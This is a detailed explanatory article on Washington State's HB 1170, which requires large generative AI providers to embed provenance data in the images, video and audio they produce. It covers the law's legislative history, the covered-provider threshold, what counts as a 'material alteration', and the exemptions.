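# Washington State's AI content provenance law (HB 1170)

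## What Washington enacted in March 2026

House Bill 1170 (HB 1170) is a Washington State law that requires makers of widely used generative AI systems to put origin data into the images, video and audio those systems produce, so that users can assess whether a file came from one of the systems. Governor Bob Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 February 2027.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) became chapter 167 of the Laws of 2026 and is four pages long. It applies to a "covered provider", roughly a company whose publicly available system has more than a million monthly users. The duty also covers existing material that such a system has "materially altered", such as a real photograph that AI has substantially reworked. Companies owe all this only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable", a qualifier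 that will matter a good deal in practice.

### The basic terms

Generative AI learns patterns from a large body of examples and uses them to produce new text, pictures, sound or video, as Richmond explains in *AI bills aim at transparency, protection of intellectual property*. The enacted law defines it more narrowly, as technology that applies machine learning, or computational techniques at least as complex, "to generate images, audio, or video", which leaves out text. The bill as first filed, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1170* (2025), included text in the definition, but its marking duties covered only images, video and audio. A chatbot's essay therefore needs no mark under the enacted law and would have needed none under the original bill.

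The provenance of a digital file is the history of how it was created and what has happened to it since. The enacted law defines "provenance data" as data placed in a file or its metadata so that others can verify the file's authenticity, origin or history of changes.

The law lets companies use either metadata or a watermark. Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound, such as the date or the software that made it. The 2025 bill defined the word and the enacted law does not, which probably makes little difference because the ordinary meaning is clear enough. A watermark here is an imperceptible signal in the pixels or the sound itself that software can detect, unlike the visible watermark across a stock photograph.

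Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of a flooded street in Seattle and texts the result to a friend, who wants to know whether it is real. The friend can look for errors such as garbled shop signs or misplaced reflections, or run software that estimates from the pixels how likely it is that a machine made the picture. Both methods are guesses based on appearance, and they get harder as generators improve. With provenance, the generator marks the picture while creating it, when its source is known, by writing a record into the file or a signal into the pixels. The friend's software can look for that mark later. If the mark survives being texted, the friend learns that the picture came from that generator. The mark doesn't show whether the street flooded, although an AI-made photograph is poor evidence that it did.

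### The nine sections

In the order of the enacted text, the sections cover:

1. Definitions of artificial intelligence, covered provider, generative artificial intelligence and provenance data.
2. The duty to include provenance data and make it hard to remove, with a privacy limit and the meaning of "materially altered".
3. Protection for trade secrets, and an exclusion for business-to-business uses and sales.
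4. Enforcement by the attorney general alone, through the state's Consumer Protection Act, and a ban on waivers.
5. Exemptions for products that offer exclusively video games or interactive experiences, and for systems that only upscale, compress or remove noise.
6. A separate duty on government agencies to tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI system.
7. Placement of sections 1 to 5 and 9 in Title 19 of the Revised Code of Washington, the state's collected statutes.
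8. Placement of section 6 in Title 42 of the same code.
9. The effective date, 1 February 2027.

Sections 2 and 4 matter most to companies. Section 6, which the Senate added late, concerns conversations with public agencies rather than media files. The act has no severability clause, the common provision that keeps the rest of a law in force if a court strikes down one part.

### From first filing to signature

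Representative Clyde Shavers, a Democrat from Oak Harbor, was the bill's prime sponsor, and eight other representatives co-sponsored it. They prefiled it on 6 January 2025, and the House first read it a week later. A House technology committee recommended a revised text that month, but the bill got no floor vote in 2025. The committee revised it again in January 2026, which is why the official title includes "second substitute".

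The House passed the bill by 56 votes to 37 on 13 February 2026. Opposition in committee had come from the minority party. Its ranking members on the technology and appropriations committees both signed reports against the bill, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), the staff analysis of the bill as finally passed. The House version closely followed a California law. It would have required companies to provide a free detection tool and offer users a visible label, but the enacted law requires neither.

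The Senate then replaced the whole text in stages. Its environment, energy and technology committee did most of the rewriting on 24 February, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026). On 2 March, the Ways and Means Committee exempted state, local and tribal governments from the marking duty. The last substantive change came on the Senate floor on 4 March, when an amendment by Senator Liias, the Washington State Legislature's *1170-S2.E AMS LIIA S5937.1* (2026), added a requirement that provenance data "must allow a user to assess" whether the provider's system made or materially altered the content. Without this requirement, the operative section would have made companies include provenance data without specifying what anyone must be able to learn from it.

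The Senate passed the new text the same day, 46 to 3. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 11 March by 55 votes to 38, one day before the session's scheduled end.

The rewrite changed some minds. In February Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association, a trade group, told a Senate hearing that the bill was "unworkable" and that its definitions conflicted with other states' laws, as Sanford (2026) reported in *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots*. After the first rewrite, Senate staff listed Harris among the witnesses in favour at the Ways and Means hearing, together with Rose Feliciano of TechNet, another industry group. The summary of the supporting testimony mentions the focus on large public providers and the "commercially and technically reasonable" standard. Ranking members of the minority party in the Senate signed the Ways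 and Means report recommending passage, but in the House the totals barely changed between the two votes, so dropping the detection tool and the label did not resolve what divided its members.

HB 1170 was one of the few AI bills to pass in a session that considered many. Sanford wrote in early March that Washington had no major AI regulation, and listed several proposals that had already failed, including rules for "high-risk" AI systems, limits on algorithmic price-setting and new transparency requirements for training data. Shavers had also sponsored a transparency bill, HB 1168, which would have required developers to post the data they used to train their systems.

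### The purpose its backers gave

The enacted law contains no statement of purpose. The Washington State Legislature's *Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026), an earlier text, included one, which stated that reliable provenance data could help the public assess the "accuracy and authenticity" of synthetic content and so reduce the risks of misinformation. It is easy to see how such data could help people judge authenticity, but its value for judging accuracy is more doubtful. A record of origin doesn't show whether a picture depicts something true, and a genuine camera photograph with a false caption misleads people just as well. The Senate removed the passage, so the best guide to the law's purpose is now its backers' public statements.

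In early March, while the Senate was still working on the text, Shavers told Sanford that if an AI system generated or altered something, "the public deserves clear notice". At the signing, Governor Ferguson said that AI-generated content had "rapidly proliferated on social media and the internet" and that people needed to know "what is human-made and what is machine-generated", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ferguson signs AI protection bills as public increasingly embraces the technology*. Axios's *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* also quoted him as saying that clear marking would better protect Washingtonians against "confusion, deception and misinformation".

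Ferguson also gave a personal reason for the law, as Nickelsburg (2026) reported in *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*. The governor often sees something on a phone and wonders, "Is that AI, or is it real?", and called telling the difference "virtually impossible these days". This is a fair argument for provenance over inspection, because a record from the moment of creation is useful if a reasonably careful adult cannot tell by looking. But it promises somewhat more than the law delivers. HB 1170 marks only the output of large AI systems, so an unmarked picture could come from a camera, a small company's generator, or a large company's generator whose mark has been lost. The law can help people recognise some machine-generated content, but it cannot by itself certify that anything is human-made.

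Nickelsburg writes that Ferguson asked legislators to draft HB 1170, but the bill does not appear among the governor's formal requests. The Washington Governor's Office's *Governor Ferguson announces slate of 6 Governor Request Bills for 2026* lists the six bills he requested for the session. One of them is the chatbot bill that Ferguson signed alongside HB 1170, so the most likely explanation is that the two bills were confused.

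### The chatbot law signed the same day

That other law is House Bill 2225, which governs AI companion chatbots, systems that converse in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship with a user across many conversations. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that (every hour for minors), and to have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. HB 1170 covers the data inside media files, so a company whose companion chatbot also generates media may have to comply with both laws.

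### Summaries that describe an older bill

Many published summaries of HB 1170 describe a version that never became law. Sanford (2026), in *Gov. Ferguson signs some of Washington's first AI regulations into law*, reported that large developers would have to make detection tools available to the public, and Axios wrote much the same. A legal tracker's page, *Washington*, gives the start date as 1 January 2028. The detection tool requirement and the 2028 date both come from the House version.

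The legislature's own reports make this an easy mistake. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), the staff report on the bill "as amended by the Senate", mostly summarizes the House version, including a test based on $500 million in annual revenue, and lists what the Senate removed only afterward. A later edition of the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report E2SHB 1170* (2026), which covers the bill as it passed the Senate, gives a limit on fines of $100,000 per covered provider. A Senate committee added a penalty of that size in February, but the figure is not in the text that Ferguson signed.

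## Which companies count as covered providers

HB 1170's marking duty applies only to a "covered provider". The enacted text applies this term to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a system for generative AI, provided that the system has more than a million monthly users and that consumers in Washington can publicly access it for personal use. The definition excludes state, local and tribal governments.

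Most of the biggest AI companies will easily be able to tell whether they qualify. It will be harder to tell for mid-sized companies, apps that run on another company's model, and products in which image generation is one feature among many. Much of the uncertainty arises because the act never defines "system".

### The parts of the test

The opening verbs cover anyone who makes a generator, whether a corporation, a non-profit or a single programmer, but not the people who use it or the websites where they post the results. A social network full of AI-made videos has no duties under HB 1170 unless it also produces a generator. In a letter to the House technology committee, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports (2026) wanted lawmakers to also require large social media sites and search engines to show users the hidden marks, as California had done in 2025, but Washington did not add that requirement.

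The threshold is based on audience size, not revenue, staff or profit. A ten-person startup with two million users can qualify, while a very rich company whose only generator attracts 200,000 people does not. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2026) paraphrases supporters as telling the House committee that the bill "does not affect small businesses". That was reasonable for the text then before the committee, which had a revenue test, but the enacted law can cover small businesses.

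A company can be covered wherever it is based, because its system only has to be publicly accessible in Washington. A developer in Paris or Shenzhen whose image generator is open to people in Washington is treated the same as one in Seattle. A company could exempt itself by blocking users in the state, but giving up a market of about eight million people to avoid adding metadata would make little business sense.

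The Senate added the phrase "to consumers for personal use", which excludes a design tool sold only to advertising agencies and an internal tool that a bank builds for its staff. The phrase probably includes a paid subscription that anyone can buy, since charging money doesn't make a service private. A product that anyone can join, but whose terms of service permit only professional use, is harder to classify. A court would probably look at who actually uses it, because otherwise a company could escape the law by adding one sentence to its terms of service.

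### How the definition changed

The enacted threshold differs slightly from the one in the original 2025 bill. That bill counted "monthly visitors or users", so a website with a gallery of AI pictures could have met the threshold by counting people who only viewed them. The enacted law counts only users. The 2025 bill also lacked the wording about consumers and personal use, so a popular workplace tool might have qualified if it was open to the public.

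In January 2026 the House technology committee threw out the user count and replaced it with three conditions, in a text that the Washington State Legislature printed as the second substitute bill:

- The company had used, or intended to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power to train a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks.
- It used that model to produce a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in Washington, leaving aside systems for business customers.
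- Together with its affiliates, it had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

Computing power means the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion. The total included later fine-tuning, so a company could not stay under the limit by splitting the work into stages. Affiliates' revenue also counted, so a large technology group could not rely on a subsidiary's small revenue. The Washington State Legislature staff report on the bill as it passed the House describes the same computing power and revenue tests.

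Both numbers match those in Counsel Stack's copy of California's law on frontier models, the models that take the most computing power to train. They are a poor fit for a law about realistic fakes, because a specialist image or voice generator usually takes far less computing power to train than the largest general models, and its output can be just as deceptive. Consumer Reports had tested six voice-cloning products and found that four of the companies, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayAI and Lovo, had no technical way to ensure that the speaker had consented. Such specialists would probably have fallen outside the House version. Even a large company's separate, smaller image model might not have counted, because the company had to build the public generator on the model that crossed the compute threshold.

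The House version would have applied to a large company's generator from the first day, before anyone had used it, and nobody would have had to decide what a monthly user is. But it based coverage on how powerful and rich the developer was. The harm depends more on how many people can make convincing fakes with the product, so the return to a user count looks like an improvement.

The Senate's environment, energy and technology committee made that change in a February amendment, printed as the Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 1170* (2026). Some invented companies help show how the definitions differ in practice.

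| Company | 2025 bill | House version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI lab whose popular chatbot makes images with its largest model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Specialist image generator with 5 million users and $100 million in revenue | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Wealthy lab whose only public generator has 50,000 users | Not covered | Covered if the model is large enough | Not covered |
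| Portrait app with 5 million users, running on a licensed model | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable |
| Generator with 2 million users, sold only to businesses | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Where the million users must be

The enacted definition sets a user threshold but does not specify where the users must be. The Senate Ways and Means Committee's amendment, the Washington State Legislature's *E2SHB 1170* (2026), ends with a staff "effect" statement that describes a covered provider as having more than a million monthly users "within Washington". Hoodline's *Olympia Cracks Down* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports the threshold the same way.

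The law would cover a broad group of successful consumer apps if the million monthly users are counted worldwide, but only services that about one in eight Washingtonians uses every month if they are counted within the state. Washington has about one in 42 of the country's people, so a service with five million users spread evenly across the United States would have roughly 120,000 in the state. It would need about 42 million nationwide to reach a million in Washington.

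The grammar of the definition favours counting users worldwide. It first requires a system to have more than a million monthly users, and then requires it to be "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state". The geographic phrase follows "publicly accessible" and most naturally modifies only that phrase. The 2025 bill had the same structure, and senators could have changed its meaning by adding just two words.

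A company with a million users worldwide but far fewer in Washington would be unwise to assume that it is exempt. The local reading has some support, since senators had the effect statement in front of them when they voted, and a state usually concerns itself with services that matter to its own residents. But the statement is unreliable evidence because it also lists the $100,000 penalty, which the committee had already removed from the text above it. Whoever compiled the statement seems to have copied lines from the earlier committee draft, where the "within Washington" description also appeared beneath a definition that lacked those words. The Washington State Legislature's report on the two committees' work has the same inconsistency, giving no location for the users in its summary but placing them in Washington in its list of effects.

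### Whose users count, and for what

Summit Law Group, a Seattle law firm, warns in *What Lawyers and AI Companies Need to Know About Washington's HB 1170* that regulators might add together the user counts of a company's separate products, and it advises companies to audit their users across all of them. For example, if a company has an image app with 600,000 monthly users and a music generator with 700,000, neither product reaches the threshold alone, but the combined count exceeds it if few people use both.

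The wording suggests that users are counted separately for each system, because it refers to a system that "has" a million users. The company in this example would then have no duties under the law. This is less certain if both products share an account, an interface or an underlying model, because a regulator could plausibly treat them as one system with two functions.

Suppose a company's chatbot has 50 million users and its experimental video generator has 20,000. The company is a covered provider because of the chatbot. Its duty applies to content from "the covered provider's generative artificial intelligence system", which could mean the system that crossed the threshold or any generator the company makes. The first reading fits the singular noun. The second would avoid puzzling the public with marks on content from only one of the company's two products.

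Another question is what a person must do to count as a user. A chatbot might have three million monthly users, of whom only 200,000 ever ask for a picture. It is well over the threshold if the "system" is the whole chatbot, but well under if the system is only the component that makes images. The same problem arises for a photo editor with one generative tool, such as one that fills a gap in a picture with invented scenery. Ten million people may use the editor to crop and brighten photographs, while half a million use the generative tool.

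A company could argue that only people who use its generative feature should count, because the law defines generative AI as technology that generates "images, audio, or video." Counting everyone who uses the product seems more natural for a chatbot, where people use a single interface and may ask for text or a picture in the same conversation. It is less natural for an editor with a generative feature, because most of the product is ordinary software. Under either count, the marking duty covers only files that the generative feature creates or materially alters, so the editor's other output would need no mark.

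The act sets no averaging period for counting users, so it is unclear how it treats an app that attracts 1.5 million people in March and has 300,000 left by June. On a strict reading, the app would become covered in March and stop being covered later. The act also has no rule for counting people who have several accounts or use a service without one, and it doesn't require companies to publish or report their user figures. California has since dropped the user threshold from its own law, which removes such disputes there.

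At the House hearing in January 2026, a witness warned that the definition of covered provider "may cause challenges for enforcement". The witness was from either the trade group TechNet or the attorney general's office. Both sent witnesses who took no side, and the Washington State Legislature's report doesn't specify which of them made the remark. It concerned an earlier definition, but it applies at least as well to the enacted one, because companies hold the user data and outsiders can only estimate it.

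### Pictures drawn by code

A chatbot can produce a diagram of a bicycle without an image generator by writing a short program, or a list of lines and curves, that a web browser turns into a picture. The enacted definition leaves out text, and computer code is text. On this reading, the AI system has not generated an image, and a company whose chatbot produces pictures only this way is not a covered provider, however many users it has.

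The definition covers "technology" that uses machine learning to generate images, which could include a chatbot app that writes code to draw a bicycle, runs it and displays the picture. The user asked for a picture and got one. The argument for including the app is weaker if it only provides the code for someone to run elsewhere.

Most code-drawn pictures are charts, icons and simple illustrations, which people rarely mistake for photographs, so the attorney general has little reason to test whether the definition covers them. The definition does not depend on realism, but the question could matter more if code-drawn pictures became realistic.

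A company whose text-based chatbot reads its answers aloud in a synthetic voice may count as a covered provider even if it never produces images, because the chatbot probably generates audio.

### Licensed models and the business-to-business exclusion

Many apps have no AI model of their own and pay to use one that another company runs, sending it each user request. A portrait app that works this way and has five million monthly users would be well above the threshold, but the enacted text makes it hard to tell who must mark the portraits.

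One answer is the app company, which wrote the software that consumers open, chose the instructions that go to the model, and offers the result to the public. If the "system" is the whole product, the app company "codes" or "otherwise produces" it. The developer would seem to be responsible if the system is instead the model, which the developer made and the app company only rents. But a separate clause of the act excludes "business-to-business uses, sales, licensing, or distribution" of generative AI systems, and renting a model to an app company is a business-to-business arrangement. On this reading, neither company has to mark the pictures that five million people get.

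The first answer is better. A system that has monthly users and is accessible to consumers for personal use sounds like a finished product, not a model running on a remote server. This reading also avoids excluding a large share of consumer apps. Still, an app company could reasonably argue that it produces an interface and another company produces the generative AI.

The gap comes partly from the Senate's rewrite. Earlier versions of the bill required developers to bind their licensees by contract to keep a system's ability to mark its output, and the Senate removed that requirement. Consumer Reports had already called it a potential loophole, because licensees could keep the ability without using it, and had asked that licensees be required to include the mark in their output.

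On 13 February the House had also adopted an amendment by Representative Barnard (Washington State Legislature, *2SHB 1170*, 2026) that would have exempted a business from the licence terms if it used a system internally and did not offer it to the general public. That distinction was sensible, since a bank's internal presentations pose little risk to the public and a portrait app might pose more. The enacted exclusion covers all business licensing, whether or not the business offers the system to the public.

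The word "uses" creates another problem when a developer runs the same image generator for consumers and corporate customers. The developer must mark the consumers' pictures, but the exclusion appears to let it leave a corporate customer's unmarked, even if that customer is an advertising agency that will show them to millions of people. It is unclear whether the exclusion also covers an advertisement that a shoe company makes with an ordinary consumer account. The provider can't easily know the purpose of each request, so marking everything from the consumer service would be simplest.

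The business-to-business exclusion helped the bill politically. The trade association Washington Retail first opposed HB 1170 and then moved to neutral, and its *AI bills signed into law as Olympia’s focus on artificial intelligence grows* (2026) mentions the business-to-business limits in describing how the bill improved. Summit Law Group calls the law's exceptions narrow and cautions companies against relying on them. That is prudent advice for a client, but the wording of the business-to-business clause doesn't confine it to dealings that never reach the public, so the clause is narrow only if courts add that limit.

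### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. Anyone with a suitable computer can then run the model privately. The developer has clearly "produced" something that consumers in Washington can get for personal use, but may not know how many people run it in a given month. Downloads are a poor substitute for that count, because one person may download a model five times or share a single download with a whole office.

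Representative Penner proposed an amendment (Washington State Legislature, *2SHB 1170*, 2026) that would have excluded anyone who provided a model under an open source licence with public weights. (The amendment describes these as the weights "used to train the model", but training produces the weights.) The House rejected the amendment on 13 February. The vote is some evidence that members did not want a blanket exemption for open models, but it is weak evidence about the enacted law because the Senate later replaced the definition that the amendment would have changed.

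The developer is most likely to be covered if it also hosts the model on a website. If more than a million people use the model there each month, the developer qualifies because those users can be counted. It is doubtful that its duty would then extend to pictures made with private copies. Those pictures arguably come from the covered provider's system, but the provider doesn't operate the copies, and the law requires only what is commercially and technically reasonable. Another company that builds a popular app on the free model may also qualify, for the same reasons as the portrait app.

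### Games, interactive experiences and online shops

The marking rules do not apply to a product, service, website or application that provides "exclusively video game or interactive experiences". The exemption makes sense for games because players are unlikely to mistake AI-generated game content for real footage.

"Interactive experiences" is much vaguer, and the act doesn't define it. The phrase's position next to "video game" suggests something closer to entertainment. In everyday language, an image generator is also interactive, since a person types a request, sees a result and asks for changes. But that reading would exempt the products the law is meant to regulate, and courts try to avoid such readings. Consumer Reports nevertheless thought the exemption in the earlier bill "overbroad" and proposed limiting it to material that users do not generate themselves, which the legislature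 did not adopt.

The 2025 bill exempted games, interactive experiences, and television, streaming and movie services. The House committee added online retail in January 2026. The Senate's environment committee dropped the whole exemption, and Ways and Means then restored it for games, interactive experiences and retail, but not for television, streaming or movies. The resulting definition of interactive experiences oddly includes selling goods online and letting customers "browse, select, and purchase items virtually".

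The law probably exempts a clothing shop with a virtual fitting room, where customers upload a photograph and see themselves in a coat, because the feature helps them select an item. Otherwise, the law covers this sort of realistic alteration of a real person. The risk is usually low, but it is higher if the shop sells swimwear and a customer uploads a photograph of someone else.

A shop that adds a general image generator to its website, open to anyone for any purpose, may lose the exemption for that site because the site no longer provides "exclusively" a shopping experience. If the shop offers the generator as a separate app, the app must qualify on its own, because the exemption applies to products, not companies. A seller of custom T-shirts is a borderline case. Its service looks like retail when customers type a description, receive an AI-made design and order the shirt, but not if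 they can also download the picture without buying anything.

### Public bodies

The bill as filed in 2025 had no exclusion for governments. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1170* (2025) added one for government agencies and tribal nations, and the House version kept a similar exclusion. In February 2026, Representative Penner proposed an amendment, printed as the Washington State Legislature's *2SHB 1170* (2026), to remove the exclusion for public entities, but the House rejected it.

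The Senate's first rewrite then dropped the exclusion. Joshua Johnston of WaTech, the state's technology agency, told the Ways and Means Committee that the agency lacked the resources to meet the technical requirements and asked for an exemption for state agencies, according to the Washington State Legislature's Senate report. The committee exempted state agencies, along with local and tribal governments. Few public bodies are likely to run an image generator with a million monthly users, so WaTech's concern is a little hard to follow and the exemption has very little effect on the public.

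### OpenAI and Anthropic

Nickelsburg, reporting for the Seattle public radio station KUOW, names OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that will have to add disclosures to their chatbots. Hoodline claims that Governor Ferguson "explicitly pointed to" both companies. KUOW's report does not support that, because the two names appear in the reporter's own words and none of its quotations from Ferguson mentions a company.

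Nickelsburg's sentence also refers to HB 1170 and the companion chatbot law together, so it may be accurate for a company that only one of them covers. It gives the threshold as a million monthly "subscribers", but the law's term is "users". An app with 100,000 paying subscribers and three million people on its free tier is therefore well above the law's threshold.

OpenAI is easy to classify as a covered provider because it makes ChatGPT, which generates images, is open to consumers in Washington and has hundreds of millions of users worldwide. Even if the law required a million of them to live in Washington, ChatGPT would almost certainly have enough.

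Whether HB 1170 covers Anthropic depends on what its chatbot, Claude, produces, because the size of Claude's audience matters only if Claude meets the law's definition of generative AI. Claude is best known for writing text and code. If it makes pictures only by writing code that draws them, Anthropic has a good argument that the law doesn't apply, though not a certain one if Claude's own app displays the finished picture. The attorney general would have a stronger case if Claude spoke its replies in a synthetic voice, unless Anthropic licensed the voice from another company, which would raise the same question as the portrait app about who produces the system.

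## Which images, video and audio must be marked

A covered provider must put provenance data in "any video, image, or audio content", or any combination of these, that its generative AI system creates or materially alters. The enacted text published by the Washington State Legislature does not limit this requirement to realistic or harmful content, so both a cartoon and a fake photograph of a collapsed bridge must be marked. An advertising jingle must be marked too, because audio includes music as well as speech.

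The duty does not cover text or computer code. When Representative Penner asked about code at a House Appropriations hearing in January 2026, staff answered that the bill "does not apply to text", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee hears bill to require provenance tools* (2026), an AI-written summary. Staff were describing an earlier version, but the enacted law defines generative AI more narrowly, so their answer is even more likely to hold.

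Whether an output needs a mark depends on its form. A speech that a chatbot writes is text and needs no mark, but the same speech in a synthetic voice is audio and needs one. In an AI-made slide presentation, the pictures need marks but the text doesn't. A screenshot of a chatbot's essay is an image, but the chatbot company doesn't have to mark it because the user's phone made it.

Marking is less straightforward when AI generates only part of a file. If a parent asks an AI system to add music to a video of a school play, the system creates the music but leaves the pictures unchanged. A single mark on the file would probably satisfy the act, which doesn't require the mark to identify the artificial part, but a viewer who found it might wrongly conclude that the play was fake.

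### What counts as "created"

The act doesn't define "created", but the word's ordinary meaning covers the most common case, in which someone types a request and the system returns a picture. The act makes no exception for trivial results, so a tiny generated icon counts.

Edits are harder to classify because many image generators produce a whole new picture that closely resembles the uploaded photograph, rather than retouching part of it. The attorney general could argue that the system "created" this picture, while the company could argue that it only altered the user's photograph. The exception for minor modifications covers only alterations, so if every redrawn picture counted as created, the exception would almost never apply to these systems. A court would therefore probably treat the result as an alteration if it is recognisably the user's own photograph. A selfie turned into an oil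 painting of a Roman emperor is closer to a new image.

A chatbot's spoken reply that plays once and disappears also seems to be "audio content". The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the European Union's AI Act allow an exception for live material that nobody records, if marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know that AI is producing it. Washington's law has no such exception, so a company would have to argue that marking live sound isn't "commercially and technically reasonable". That argument is weak if the company can watermark the sound as it plays.

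### The two tests for "materially altered"

The original 2025 bill required a hidden mark only on content that an AI system created. It mentioned "altered" content elsewhere but never defined the word. In an amendment printed in February 2026, the Senate's environment, energy and technology committee extended the requirement to materially altered content and added the definition.

The law defines a material alteration as "a significant change that substantially alters the data in content". The definition excludes minor modifications that don't significantly change the "perceived content or meaning".

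These tests can give different results. Brightening a 12-megapixel photograph changes nearly all the red, green and blue values of its 12 million pixels but leaves the scene as it was. Changing one digit on a bank statement in a photograph that size might affect a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, less than 0.1% of the picture, but turn a debt of $3,000 into one of $8,000.

| Edit by the AI system | Change to the data | Change to the meaning | Mark required? |
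|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten the whole photograph | Large | None | No |
| Put the people in a war zone | Large | Large | Yes |
| Remove a speck of dust | Small | None | No |
| Change one digit on a bank statement | Small | Large | Unclear |

The bank statement is the troubling case because the meaning test can exempt an edit from the duty but can't add one that fails the data test. Read literally, the definition would leave out some of the most deceptive edits because they are small.

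"Data" can also mean the information that a picture conveys, and on that reading the digit is the most important data in the photograph. This seems the better reading, since counting pixels is an odd way to decide whether a change is "significant", but it is far from certain. Summit Law Group describes the test in terms of changes to the content's "underlying data", and the Washington House staff report also summarises the definition using only its data test. Neither discusses a small edit with a large effect on meaning, and the staff report carries a notice that it is not a statement of legislative intent.

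The problem may be smaller in practice, because an AI editor that redraws the whole photograph to change one digit will alter data throughout the file, so the edit could meet even the literal test. The doubt is mostly about tools that replace only a selected patch. The European Commission avoids this doubt by treating an alteration as substantial if the system significantly manipulates either the input data or "its semantics", meaning what the material conveys.

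### The listed minor modifications

The act names these as minor modifications:

- changes to brightness, contrast or colour, along with sharpening and saturating
- applying filters
- resizing, scaling and cropping
- format conversions, such as saving a PNG picture as a JPEG
- resampling, which recalculates a file with a different number of pixels or sound samples
- denoising, which removes grain or hiss, and removing background noise from audio

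Being on the list probably isn't enough to exempt an edit. The exception covers minor modifications "that do not lead to" significant changes in what people perceive or understand, and the most natural reading is that listed edits must also meet this condition. For example, turning a grey Seattle sky deep orange is a colour change, but it could make people think there was a wildfire. A company might argue that the legislature meant the list to provide certainty, so that engineers wouldn't have to judge the meaning of every picture. That aim is sensible, but this reading would leave the condition with almost no effect.

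It is also unclear whether the list is complete. The environment committee's draft introduced it with "include, but are not limited to". The Ways and Means Committee's text shortened this to "include", and the staff statement of its effects doesn't explain why. *Including Without Limitation*, from Adams on Contract Drafting, quotes a Virginia appeals court's view that "include" generally implies an incomplete list, and notes that Black's Law Dictionary gives the longer phrase the same meaning. But the enacted law uses "including, but not limited to" in its exemption for interactive experiences, which suggests that the drafters knew how to mark a list as open when they wanted to.

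The list is probably not exhaustive, but whether it is makes little practical difference. For example, straightening a tilted horizon moves nearly every pixel in a photograph and isn't on the list. Even if the list were exhaustive, a company could still argue that straightening a photograph is not a "significant change".

None of this applies to someone who crops a photograph with a phone's ordinary editing software, however misleading the result.

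### Upscaling, noise reduction and compression

A separate exemption covers "systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction, or compression". Upscaling enlarges a picture or video by adding pixels, and compression makes a file smaller. Representative Couture proposed the exemption in a floor amendment, which the House adopted on 13 February 2026. The environment committee's rewrite left it out, and Ways and Means restored it. The amendment gives no reason for the exemption, but it is likely meant to keep ordinary footage from looking artificial, since cameras and video services routinely use such tools.

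This exemption depends on what the system is for, so the result can change the meaning of a picture and still need no mark. That matters for generative upscalers, which invent detail. To enlarge a face from 100 by 100 pixels to 400 by 400, the software has to supply 150,000 extra pixels. Older methods blend neighbouring pixels, which gives a blurry result. A generative upscaler draws plausible eyelashes and teeth, and may produce the face of somebody who doesn't exist. It can also invent the number on a blurred licence plate, with worse consequences if anyone relies on it.

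A standalone upscaling app is fairly clearly exempt because of the words "used solely". If the same tool is a button inside a general image generator, the system has other uses and the exemption doesn't apply. The company would have to rely on "scaling" and "resampling" in the list of minor modifications, which should protect a faithful enlargement but probably not one that changes a face. The law could therefore treat two identical pictures differently because they came from different products. This is hard to justify, since both pictures are equally likely to mislead a viewer.

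An upscaler that also accepts requests such as "add freckles" is no longer used solely for upscaling. A tool that enlarges pictures and removes grain probably still qualifies for the exemption, because the exemption covers both functions and it would be strange for a tool to lose it by combining them.

### Applying the definition to common edits

The act gives no examples of material alterations, as Summit Law Group points out. The firm advises companies to work out with their engineers and lawyers which alterations are material. The answers below are based on the act's wording, since no court can have applied the law before it takes effect.

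**Removing a person from a photograph.** This almost certainly requires a mark if the person is prominent, because object removal isn't on the list and the edit changes the "perceived content" whatever the user's motive. It's less certain for a distant stranger on a beach, who occupies few pixels and adds little to the picture. If the stranger witnessed a crime, removing them changes the picture's meaning a great deal, but the system can't detect that.

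Replacing the sky in a photograph very likely requires a mark, because it usually changes much of the data and shows viewers different weather. The act refers to perceived content "or" meaning, so a company can't avoid marking a holiday photograph by arguing that its message is the same. Making the existing sky somewhat bluer needs no mark because it only changes the colour.

**Smoothing a face with a "filter"** is the least certain of the common edits. "Applying filters" is on the list, but the word can mean a colour tint, a mathematical blur or a social media effect that changes the shape of someone's jaw. Light smoothing of the skin is probably exempt. Reshaping the face probably isn't, because a company shouldn't be able to avoid the duty by calling any effect a filter. Even smoothing can matter if it removes a bruise from a photograph of an alleged assault. California's similar list,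 in the text published by CalMatters (2026), omits filters.

**Cropping can reverse a photograph's meaning.** Suppose a photograph shows a man raising his arm to protect himself from an attacker. With the attacker cropped out, he appears to be threatening the woman beside him. The exception lists "cropping", but this crop fails the condition about meaning, so the exception shouldn't apply. The company could still argue that deleting part of a picture doesn't "substantially" alter the data in what remains. The wording slightly favours requiring a mark, but a court could reasonably disagree.

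**Dubbing a speaker into another language in a cloned voice** almost certainly requires marking. Even if the translation is accurate, the system has "created" new audio. If it also adjusts the speaker's lips to fit the new words, it has altered the video too.

The same reasoning also applies to a person who has lost the ability to speak and uses a synthetic copy of their own voice. The European Commission treats such customised voices as exempt when they only transform a disabled person's authentic input. Washington's act has no equivalent exemption, although a witness warned the House technology committee of "unintended consequences on accessibility". A hidden mark needn't interrupt a conversation, but it could lead software to flag a person's real message as artificial.

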